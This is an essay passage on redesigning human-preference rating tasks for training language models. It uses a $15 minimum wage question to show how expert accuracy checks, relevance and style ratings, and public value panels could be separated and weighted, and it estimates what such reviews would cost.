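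Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness should be limits that a model may not cross to please its users. Within those limits, the model should be as competent as possible. It can adapt its language and manners to the user, and it should present the range of reasonable views on real trade-offs, such as growth against conservation. A trade-off counts as real if no external benchmark makes one side plainly right and neither side requires the model to break the limits.

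For accuracy, they propose forecasting scores and similar tests in place of raters' approval. These would work for predictions of next year's murder rate, but not directly for predictions about a $15 minimum wage that Congress never passes, because there will be no outcome to compare with the forecast. In that case, the floor has to rest on expert judgement of related evidence. Where experts disagree, it should require a range, since a single figure would imply too much certainty.

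A common objection is that such a floor imposes one culture's values on everyone. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence comes from a particular tradition, but reply that a claim's accuracy depends on reality, however many people believe it. This reply is convincing for factual accuracy but less so for lawfulness, which they define as the predictable and impersonal application of rules, because that is partly a political ideal. A developer could adopt the factual part of the floor without the rest.

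### The minimum wage task, redesigned

The original task showed a rater two answers to "Would a $15 federal minimum wage reduce employment?" and asked which was better. A redesigned version could collect the rater's factual and value judgements separately.

| Step | Question | Who answers | How the answers combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the prompt | What evidence would settle this? | Two trained annotators with different politics | If they disagree, they split the prompt into a factual question and a value question |
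| Check relevance | Does the answer address the question, and does it leave out anything major? | Three trained checkers | Majority vote |
| Check accuracy | Is each claim supported, contradicted, in dispute among experts, or impossible to check? What range does the evidence allow? | Three labour economists from different sides of the debate, with the main studies to hand | An answer fails if most of them find a central claim contradicted or overconfident |
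| Compare style | Which answer is clearer and more pleasant to read? | Ordinary raters, who see only answers that passed | Share of votes |
| Ask about values | If 17 million people got a raise and 1.3 million lost their jobs, would it be worth it? What if nobody lost a job? | A representative sample of the public | Keep the shares and the reasons, with no winner |

The economists would see only the claims, rewritten in plain language. This would remove most of the assertive tone that can hide errors.

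Answer A gives an official estimate and a wide range, and it passes if it states that the figures date from 2019. B fails the relevance check because it never states what would happen to jobs. C fails on accuracy because it states that no jobs would be lost, and the evidence does not justify that much confidence. The developer records A as better than both, even if most raters would have preferred B.

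The developer should record no preference between B and C, because the model shouldn't learn to prefer a confident overstatement to an evasion, or the reverse. Franzone and colleagues' order would put C, the overstatement, first because it at least attempts an answer.

The two value questions separate beliefs from values by specifying which facts to assume. Suppose 75% of the panel think the raise is worthwhile if nobody loses a job, and 50% think so if 1.3 million people do. The job losses then matter to at least a quarter of the panel, and another quarter oppose the raise either way. A plain vote on the policy would not show this. Kazeev and Phan consider such questions a real but only partial improvement, because people's existing beliefs can still affect their answers. For example, a panel member who finds the idea of no job losses absurd may not really imagine it.

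The developer could turn the panel's reasons into a checklist for grading answers to "Should the minimum wage rise to $15?", so that an answer loses marks for leaving out a consideration that many people care about. The developer would not train the model to announce the panel's verdict. Nobody seems to have tried the whole design, although most of its parts have precedents.

### Who sorts the questions, and who pays

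Someone has to decide which questions are empirical, and a developer could abuse that power by calling an embarrassing fact a matter of values. On an ordinary preference form, each rater makes this decision privately, by her own definition, and leaves no record. A written sorting step at least gives outsiders something to check. They should check it, because Coyne warns that a company may credit experts or the public with a decision it made itself.

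Sorters also need a test that can identify a factual question even when people dispute the answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) classed preferences as objective if their labels were uncontroversial and subjective if their labels were potentially controversial. By that definition, a question about last year's crime figures could count as subjective just because people argue about it. Sorters can avoid this mistake by asking what evidence would settle the question. The paper's best labelling method matched the original human labels on 87% of objective pairs and 77% of subjective pairs.

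Experts also make mistakes, and sometimes they all make the same one. To be useful for checking claims, they only need to be wrong less often than the raters they replace. Asking experts for a range, such as an economist's estimate of "between zero and 3.7 million", reduces the effect of errors by allowing for uncertainty. The developer should record the date and reasons for each verdict, so that it can be reopened when new research appears.

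Expert time is expensive, but most prompts contain nothing for experts to check. At $250 an hour, three experts who each spend ten minutes on a pair of answers cost $125. Reviewing 10,000 pairs would cost $1.25 million, but if 2% of them include a contested claim, reviewing only those would cost $25,000. The cost could be lower still, because one careful review of the minimum wage research can cover every answer on the subject for a while.

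Separate ratings still need weights to guide training. Coyne replies that a single overall score also has weights, but they are unstated, and that the choice of weights can be given to the designers, to people with evidence or to the public. Sometimes the exact weights hardly matter. In comparisons of speech, *SpeechCritic* (2026) added up raters' votes on five qualities with equal weights. The total predicted the raters' overall preference 93.0% of the time for English–Japanese and 82.6% for English–Spanish. A more flexible formula did no better for English–Japanese.

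Equal weights are harder to defend when one of the qualities is accuracy. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the weights depend on the prompt, and that accuracy matters far more than politeness on knowledge questions. The redesigned task goes further by making accuracy a requirement, so other qualities can't make up for its absence. The checkers have to concentrate on major errors, because otherwise a clear answer with one wrong date would lose to an unreadable answer with no errors.

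Someone must then decide which errors are major. Dating the 2019 estimate to 2018 would probably be minor, but leaving out that the job losses could be close to zero would be major, because it could change a reader's mind about the policy. This decision depends on how much harm each error would do, so the economists should not make it alone.
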